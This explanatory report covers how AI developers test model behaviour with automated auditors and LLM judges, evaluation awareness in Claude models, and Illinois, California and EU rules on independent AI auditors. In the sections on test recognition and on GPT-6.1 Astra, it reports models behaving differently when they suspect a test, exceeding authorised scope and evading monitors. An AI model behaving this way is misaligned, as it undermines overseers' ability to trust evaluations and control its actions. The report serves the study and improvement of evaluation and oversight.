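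Bloom instead counts severe cases. A researcher describes one behaviour, a model invents scenarios that might elicit it, and Bloom reports the elicitation rate, usually the share of transcripts that score at least 7. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) suggests discovering a behaviour with Petri and then measuring it with Bloom. Because the scenarios are built to provoke the behaviour, the measured rate will usually be much higher than the rate in ordinary use.

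### How well the judges match people

Anthropic advises Petri's users to check the judge against a small set of transcripts they have read themselves. For Bloom, Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours and had eleven or twelve models score the same transcripts (the paper gives both numbers). They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the judge and the people put the transcripts in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest correlation, 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75.

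With only 40 transcripts, the 95% interval for the better figure runs from roughly 0.74 to 0.93. Each behaviour had only three or four transcripts, so the result can't show that the judge is good at recognising a particular behaviour, such as sabotage. The researchers had refined the judge's prompt by studying these two models' mistakes, which they think probably helped both models.

As with the essay markers, a judge's scores can correlate highly with people's even if the judge is stricter or more lenient, and here that difference changes the elicitation rate. Suppose people score ten transcripts 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7 and 8, and the judge scores each two points higher. The correlation is perfect, but with a cut-off of 7 the elicitation rate is 60% by the judge's scores and 20% by the people's. Gupta and colleagues therefore also sorted the scores into low, medium and high. Opus 4.1 and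 the human labellers agreed most consistently on the low and high groups, which matter most for that cut-off.

Another test of Bloom needed no human labels. Instructions that the judge couldn't see gave a Claude model one of ten odd habits, such as flattery. Bloom's scores separated the altered model from the unaltered one for nine of the ten habits. The exception was self-promotion, which the unaltered model turned out to do just as often. The test was fairly easy, because a habit that a model is told to display is probably more obvious than one it picked up in training.

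The results also depend on which model plays the user. One altered model became more cheerful as a conversation went on. It scored only about one point higher than the unaltered model when GPT-5 played the user, but about six points higher when other models did. A low score can therefore mean either that the tested model behaves well or that the simulated user failed to draw out the behaviour.

### The system card for Claude Opus 5.5

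Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) claims that it has the best scores of any model so far on the company's automated behavioural audit, which works like Petri but on a larger scale. The audit of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, consisted of 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios, according to the summary *Automated Behavioral Audit*.

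The audit is only one of the grounds for release. The table lists the main safety claims in the announcement and in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

| Claim about Opus 5.5 | Basis | Uncertainty or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Best alignment scores to date | An LLM judge's scores in thousands of simulated scenarios | Anthropic writes that its testing still has limits |
| Low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment | Anthropic's overall judgement, explained in a separate risk report | The rating used to be "very low" |
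| AI has not caused a sustained doubling of the pace of development | Internal measures, with consistent results from outside testing | The outside testing was preliminary |
| Not capable of helping to make novel chemical or biological weapons at the level Anthropic calls CB-2 | A range of evaluations, weighed by Anthropic | The model differs only modestly from Mythos 5.1 |
| No critical way around the cybersecurity safeguards | Testing found none | Anthropic has temporarily widened the safety margin |

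The last row shows an evaluator's error rate directly affecting a release. Anthropic is keeping the wider margin while it works to reduce its classifiers' false positives, so for now the classifiers will probably block some customers' harmless requests.

Human review in the alignment assessment comes mainly from people who try the model before release. In a system card from June 2026, Anthropic presented these testers' informal reports alongside the audit, a review of training data and monitoring of internal use. Another card, which lists that monitoring under reports from pilot use, describes it as automated too. People also write the audit's scenarios and make the final judgement about risk.

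A model can score well in audits and still do poorly on other safety tests. Tested as an agent without the extra safeguards in customers' versions, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated. It was also the most willing to help with legitimate security work, so part of the explanation may be that it refuses less in general.

The audit doesn't determine Anthropic's overall risk rating either. In July 2026, Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on the audit, but in its August risk report it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic was right to give those incidents more weight than improving scores, because they showed what models did when their actions had real effects. It has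 since added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents to its alignment tests.

### Models that recognise a test

A simulated scenario is only informative if the model behaves as it would in real use. Many models can detect that they are being tested, often from small mistakes in the scenario. In one Petri transcript, the messages were dated 2024, which a model trained on later text could recognise as impossible.

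Anthropic measures this by looking inside the model. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, collects the figures:

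| Model | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

If the judge's scores are roughly right, recognition influenced more than a third of the transcripts used to support the claim that Opus 5.5 is the best-behaved model so far.

How much this matters depends on what the model would have done if it hadn't recognised the test. Suppose 1% of the audit's transcripts show severe misconduct, all of it in the 64% where recognition played no part. If the other 36% would have had the same rate without recognition, the true rate is 1% / 0.64, or about 1.6%, which is worse but not alarming. In the worst case, the model would have misbehaved in all of that 36%, and the true rate is 37%. We can't tell which case is right from the percentages in the table.

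The main complaint in cheema's post is that the Mythos 5.2 system card gives little or no indication of how much, or in which direction, recognising a test changes the model's behaviour. In June, Anthropic had reported that one of its models mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier ones, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far. To measure the effect, a developer could suppress the model's internal signs of recognition, rerun the same scenarios and publish the change in scores.

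Recognising a test doesn't always make a model look better. When Anthropic used Petri to study whistleblowing, some models tried to report their company for dumping clean water into the ocean, although the files described this as harmless. They seem to have reacted to the tone of the story and its secretive messages, and might never do this in a real office. Anthropic has also found that Claude models often mistake genuinely harmful situations for tests. If a model is careful whenever it suspects a test, some of that caution will carry over to real conversations.

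Developers can make the scenarios more realistic. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) introduced a second model that checks each of the auditor's messages and requests a rewrite if one seems implausible. Together with rewritten scenarios, this reduced Claude models' rate of recognising the test by a median of 47.3%. With a reduction of that size, a model that had recognised 40% of the scenarios as tests would recognise about 21%. The researchers measured recognition from what the models wrote in their reasoning, and had no firm evidence on how far unspoken recognition fell.

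The changes that made the tests more realistic often placed the opportunity to misbehave later in the conversation and surrounded it with routine material, and some models missed it. As a result, several models' scores for taking unrequested action fell. Someone who compared only the scores might have concluded that the models had become more restrained.

Petri's third version has an add-on called Dish that runs the test with the instructions and software a model has in real use. This removes many of the signs that the model is being tested, but the tester needs access to both the instructions and the software, which the developer always has and an outsider may not.

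### Claude's rating of its own share of research

Anthropic says it also uses its own models to estimate how much of its AI research Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does the work under human supervision. In its R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, the estimated share was under 1% for February 2026 and 26% for August.

Given the February figure, a constant false-positive rate can explain less than one percentage point of the August figure. If the rating model wrongly credited Claude with 5% of the work that people had led, for example, it would have reported about 5% in February even if Claude had led nothing. A change in the rating model or in how staff record their work could explain more. People could rule that out by labelling a sample of tasks from both months.

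It isn't obvious whether Anthropic would prefer the index to be too high or too low. A high share may impress investors, but it also strengthens the case for slowing down.

The index alone can't show whether AI has doubled the pace of development, which is the question in the Opus 5.5 system card. Suppose the 26% were a share of the time that the research used to take. If Claude did that part instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work would go 1 / (1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with work that people lead, so the real figure could be higher. Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards on his blog, reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that METR has since estimated a speed-up of about 1.9 times at Anthropic. That is close enough to 2 that a 6% error in the estimate could change the answer. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's decisions about such risks rest largely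 on impressions.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal safety tests.

This shows that internal tests can stop a release, even when the delay is costly. How much the decision relied on automated scoring is unknown. A fixed check can show that an agent contacted a server outside a permitted list, but OpenAI would need an LLM judge or a person to decide whether "tidy up this project" authorised the agent to delete an old folder. The company does not appear to have published how often the model exceeded its scope, what rate it would have accepted, or how many transcripts people read.

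Those details would help other developers decide when to stop. They would also make the decision easier to judge, since the public hears when a company calls off a release but not when it accepts similar test results.

### Fast, well informed and marking their own work

The best argument for developers' own evaluators is that they can find faults in time to fix them. Developers can test a model during training, look at its internal activity and use the real deployment software. They can also test quickly. Anthropic's researchers spent more than an afternoon building a test of how much models rely on their written reasoning, and later rebuilt it with Petri in about 15 minutes. METR (2026), by contrast, tested Opus 5.5 before release on only five tasks, with ten business days of access.

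But the developer also chooses the scenarios, the simulated user, the judge and the results to publish. Anthropic's cards even include a section in which Claude reviews the alignment assessment. Judges may also show favouritism. In the first Petri study, GPT-5 gave three OpenAI models lower scores for misaligned behaviour than other judges did. But *Section 4b*, a summary of the Mythos Preview card, puts the self-preference of two recent Claude models at under 0.2 points on a 10-point scale. Even an impartial judge may share the tested model's blind spots, as OpenAI's monitor might.

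Using judges from several companies reduces this problem. Petri 2.0's published comparison used one each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Developers can also test each other's models, since a competitor has little reason to be lenient, though it may have a reason to be harsh. In 2025, Anthropic ran its auditing agent on OpenAI's models and its own, and found concerning behaviour in all of them but no extreme misalignment.

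Anthropic has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that the tool doesn't depend on any AI company. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* now includes more than 170 scenarios, which anyone can run on a released model. Gupta and colleagues warn that models trained on published scenarios could become better at recognising tests. Anthropic keeps its own scenarios private, which avoids that risk but prevents outsiders from repeating the audit that produced Opus 5.5's record scores.

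METR's evaluation examined whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR states that it did not assess the model's alignment. METR worked without payment and approved the final summary, but Anthropic could edit the text first.

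## Audit laws and the independence of evaluators

METR could test Claude Opus 5.5 only because Anthropic let it. No law yet requires developers to have outsiders evaluate their models, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Illinois's SB 315, signed in 2026, will require the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year. California's AB 1405 and SB 813, signed the same year, regulate the auditors but don't require developers to hire one.

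| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Large developers of the most powerful models | Anyone who audits the AI controls that state law requires | Auditors that want a state designation |
| Main duty | Hire an auditor every year from 2028 | Register with the state from 2029 | Meet criteria due by January 2028 |
| Who gets the audit report | The developer, then the state and the public with redactions | The audited company | Not specified |
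| Legal effect of an audit | Can point the state to a violation | Not specified | Relevant evidence in a lawsuit, but not conclusive |

The audits defined in these laws examine a company's controls and procedures, so an auditor could complete one without testing any model.

### Illinois: a yearly audit

Illinois is the first state to require such audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires companies to hire an auditor if they both train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations (a hundred trillion trillion) and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including affiliates. The duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later.

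Each of these developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human supervision, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control. The definition does not cover a chatbot that gives thousands of people bad medical advice, or a classifier that wrongly flags one dialect more often than another.

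The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The report must also explain the auditor's methods, list the people involved and disclose their conflicts of interest. The Act limits the audit to the section on frameworks, risk assessments and public statements, though Levi and colleagues describe it as covering the Act's obligations in general. The duties to report serious incidents within 72 hours and to protect whistleblowers are in other sections.

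Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on its findings. The auditor must have access to everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. But the developer may forbid the auditor to take notes or make copies, or require it to read the material on the developer's premises.

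The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It chooses what to redact, and may remove information where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. Under the Act, even the state has a right only to the redacted report. The Illinois General Assembly also exempted from public-records requests any unredacted copies and auditors' notes that the state does receive.

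An unfavourable report can alert the state attorney general to a violation, such as a developer's failure to follow its own framework, but it doesn't block a release or trigger a fine by itself. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for one with revenue of $50 billion it is 0.002%. Bad publicity would probably cost the larger company more than the fine. Only the attorney general can seek these penalties, and the Act doesn't give private citizens a right to sue.

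Lawmakers added that last limit by amendment. Other amendments clarified the auditors' qualifications and the protection of proprietary information after Anthropic and others raised concerns, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Lawmakers also delayed the framework and audit duties until 2028, although the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### California: rules for the auditors

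From 1 January 2029, California will require anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" to register with its Government Operations Agency. The law, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines the term as an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. It has no revenue threshold and isn't limited to the most powerful models. A firm that checks a hiring tool's legally required safeguards would have to register, but METR probably wouldn't if it only measured how long a task a model can complete.

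A registered auditor must give the audited company a signed report with the scope of the audit, the results and the evidence for them. The report must also list what the auditor couldn't examine, including material gaps in the auditor's access. The auditor must keep the supporting documents for at least ten years. Neither the auditor nor the company has to publish the report.

The conflict-of-interest rules are more detailed than Illinois's. An auditor may not examine a system that it helped to design or run for the same company, so a consultancy that built a developer's monitor can't later audit it. People who held a relevant job at the company in the past 12 months may not take part, and auditors may not seek a job there during the audit. An earlier draft, also described in CalMatters, would have barred auditors from working for the company for 12 months after the audit, but the final law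 lets them start negotiating for a job as soon as the audit ends.

Lawmakers also dropped a general ban on disclosing confidential information, so confidentiality will depend mainly on contracts and other laws. An auditor may not stop its employees from telling the authorities that it has broken the registration law, or retaliate against those who do. If an auditor breaks the rules, the state can remove it from the registry after giving it a chance to correct the problem. Licensed accountants count as meeting the independence rules if they follow their profession's standards, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints about them.

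SB 813 creates a higher status, the independent verification organisation, for auditors that have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. By January 2028 the same agency must publish criteria for granting this status and procedures for suspending it. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), these organisations may charge reasonable market rates but may not accept payment that depends on the result. Their operations and management must be independent of the companies they assess. Each must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its methods and on changes to its funding that could affect its independence. It may redact the report for much the same reasons as a developer in Illinois, but it must describe the redactions and keep the redacted information for five years.

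The framework is voluntary for developers, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. McNerney's earlier drafts, which changed the legal effect of a certificate several times, would have given developers a stronger reason to take part.

Suppose criminals use a model to shut down a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues the developer. One early draft would have let the developer use the model's certificate as a defence to liability. A later draft would have made the court presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the hospital proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit that follows a standard identified by the agency is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case, so the developer can cite the audit and the hospital can question how accurate the graders behind it were.

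The drafts also narrowed what auditors would examine. One defined a covered audit as a check on whether the AI system met minimum safety, reliability or security requirements. The final version replaced this with a check on the company's internal controls. This audit is easier to carry out because accountants already know how to examine controls, but it gives less direct evidence about the model.

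Governor Gavin Newsom assembled a group of experts to report in November 2026, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. He asked them whether California should require evaluators to work inside the companies that develop the most powerful systems, and whether the state should set standards for an adequate audit.

### The EU and the White House

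The EU's AI Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but doesn't require it, NPR reports. But since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models itself. It can do so when a company's documents don't settle whether it has complied with the Act, or to investigate the most serious risks. It can demand access to the model and appoint independent experts, who don't need the developer's goodwill to be hired again.

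The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which developers can sign to show that they comply, calls for evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. An evaluation has internal validity if its result is correct for the test itself, which it won't be if the judge misses half of the harmful replies. It has external validity if the result also holds outside the test, which is doubtful when a model recognises that it is being tested. It is reproducible if other people can repeat it and get consistent results, which becomes difficult once a provider has withdrawn the judge model.

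The US federal government has so far relied on voluntary pledges. In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord, pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. Illinois will let developers follow an equivalent federal law or guidance document instead of its own Act, but only if the federal document requires independent audits, so the accord probably wouldn't qualify.

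### Who checks the graders?

None of the three state laws requires anyone to validate the automated graders used in an audit. The EU Code requires this only by implication, since a developer could hardly show internal validity with a grader whose error rate it doesn't know.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework not to release a model that succeeds in more than 1% of simulated attacks. Using an LLM judge, it measures a success rate of 0.6% and releases the model. The Illinois auditor checks that the test took place, that the result was below the limit and that the right people approved the release, and finds substantial compliance. But if the judge detects only half of the successful attacks and raises no false alarms, the true rate is 1.2%. The auditor could discover this by having people label a sample of the transcripts, but the Act doesn't require it to.

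AB 1405 comes closest to a validation rule. When auditors register, they must describe the basis for any claims they make about the accuracy, reliability or validity of their protocols, and the agency publishes the description. Outsiders could then compare an auditor that had checked its judge against 3,000 human labels with one that had used 30. However, an auditor that makes no claims doesn't have to describe anything, and auditors may redact trade secrets from their descriptions. The agency doesn't have to test whether the claims are true.

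The ten-year storage rule may help more. If an audit's result depends on an LLM judge, the documents needed to support that result should include the judge log and any human labels. Someone could then recheck a disputed verdict years later. If the log contains real users' conversations, the auditor will also store them for ten years, far longer than the EU's six-month minimum for logs from high-risk AI systems.

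The Illinois law could indirectly make it compulsory to validate automated judges. Auditors must follow "best practices", and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science already advises testers to validate automated scores against human judgements. Developers must also follow their own frameworks, so a developer that promises in its framework to validate its judges could be penalised for not doing so. This gives cautious developers a reason to leave the promise out.

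The rule against misleading statements has the opposite effect. It exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that published the 0.6% figure without ever checking its judge might struggle to show that the statement was reasonable.

Incident reporting has a similar weakness. In Illinois, developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. They have 72 hours to report, starting when they have enough facts to reasonably believe that the incident occurred. A developer whose monitor misses most deception will therefore have fewer incidents to report than one with a better monitor.

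California could require validation of automated graders without passing another law. SB 813 already requires applicants to list their benchmarks, metrics and methods. The agency could add each automated grader's sensitivity and specificity to that list, along with the number and source of the human labels used to measure them.

### Evaluators who want to be invited back

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California Assembly member who worked on both bills, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say they have to be careful "because we want them to let us back in". She asked what they avoid saying to keep their access and contracts.

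Banning pay that depends on an audit's result doesn't remove the auditor's incentive to avoid critical reports. Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer, and a critical report would raise the auditor's chance of losing the contract from 10% to 40%. The report would reduce the auditor's expected fee next year by $600,000, even though this year's fee is the same whatever the auditor finds. In Illinois the developer chooses its own auditor every year, so this incentive will remain.

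Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares letting developers choose and pay their own evaluators to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could shop around for the rating they wanted. She suggests that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common fund, an idea that Anthropic has also endorsed. From 2027 Illinois will charge each large developer a share of the cost of administering its Act, so it will have a way to collect money for such a fund. A common fund wouldn't be enough if developers could still choose their evaluators, so somebody else would have to assign them.

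Evaluators can depend on a company even if they don't charge it a fee. METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies, but it works with their unreleased models and uses their products without paying for all the computing power. NPR reports that METR has acknowledged this encourages a "cordial relationship". METR also shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and some people on one project had close personal relationships with AI company employees.

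Companies also control how much time evaluators get. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine GPT-6 Astra before its release. It reduced the scope of its assessment and then received only four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of outside evaluations, independent evaluators often need at least 20. SecureBio disclosed the reduced scope and shortened time under the same standard, so readers can take them into account.

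Illinois and California might treat the same conflict of interest differently. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to that of employees. Accenture also has a business relationship with another part of Anthropic, to promote the use of Anthropic's AI tools by other companies. If Accenture became Anthropic's auditor in Illinois, lawyers could argue over whether this relationship is a "financial interest" in Anthropic or whether that term covers only investments such as shares. California's law explicitly includes business relationships, so the question there would be whether this one could reasonably be expected to impair Accenture's independence. The press releases that announced the partnership didn't mention the possible conflict.

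Very strict independence rules could leave too few auditors. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a non-profit that lobbied for independent verification organisations, says the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, says experts will probably have encountered the people they assess earlier in their careers. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, raised a related concern that the audit industry is still developing and audits are costly, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

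More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September asking companies to rely on evaluators who have full editorial control and who disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They also want companies to give several groups of evaluators the same access as company safety staff. A company would then gain less by dropping its harshest critic, because the others might find the same faults.

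Bauer-Kahan argues that strong legal requirements can stop companies from testing merely for show. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, warns that companies tend to do the minimum when they assess a system only to satisfy the law, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Both could be right about Illinois, where the law will lead to audits of companies that would never have volunteered for one, and some of those companies will probably look for an auditor that asks few questions.

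### Saying what is missing

Companies have legitimate reasons to control what auditors take away, partly because an auditor may later work for a competitor. Illinois's security rules address this concern, as did OpenAI's when METR and Redwood Research used OpenAI devices to examine the company's monitor. But if an auditor can't copy anything, other people can't check its work. Siegel-Singh wants evaluators to share their results so that others can judge their quality.

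A redaction statement is a partial solution. In its *Frontier Risk Report*, for example, METR said it had noted every redaction important to its conclusions. The four companies covered by the report could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, but they had no right to approve the public version. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor corrections and additions in response. Under some earlier agreements, METR needed a company's approval to publish.

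METR acknowledges several limits to its statement. It decided for itself which redactions were important enough to mention, and it left out interesting supporting details without noting the omissions. Because it needs good working relationships with the companies, it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. The report is still useful, but a lack of criticism in it doesn't imply that METR approves of a company.

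The Illinois rule and METR's statement give readers different information. Suppose an auditor writes that a developer's monitor missed 40% of simulated sabotage attempts, and the developer blacks out the number. Under the Illinois law, the developer would have to state, for instance, that it had removed a test result for cybersecurity reasons. Readers still couldn't tell whether the monitor had missed 4% of attempts or 40%. If the auditor added that the number had weighed heavily in its conclusions, readers would know to be careful with the rest of the report, and an attacker would learn very little. The Illinois law doesn't require auditors to add such a statement, and a developer's confidentiality terms might prevent it.

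METR also let each company leave the exercise without public notice at any time before it approved the use of its information. If a fifth company had joined and then left because the findings looked bad, readers would have seen the same four names. Developers covered by the Illinois law won't be able to withdraw like this, because they must publish an audit report every year. They could still dismiss an auditor partway through an audit and hire another, and the Act doesn't explicitly require them to disclose the first one.
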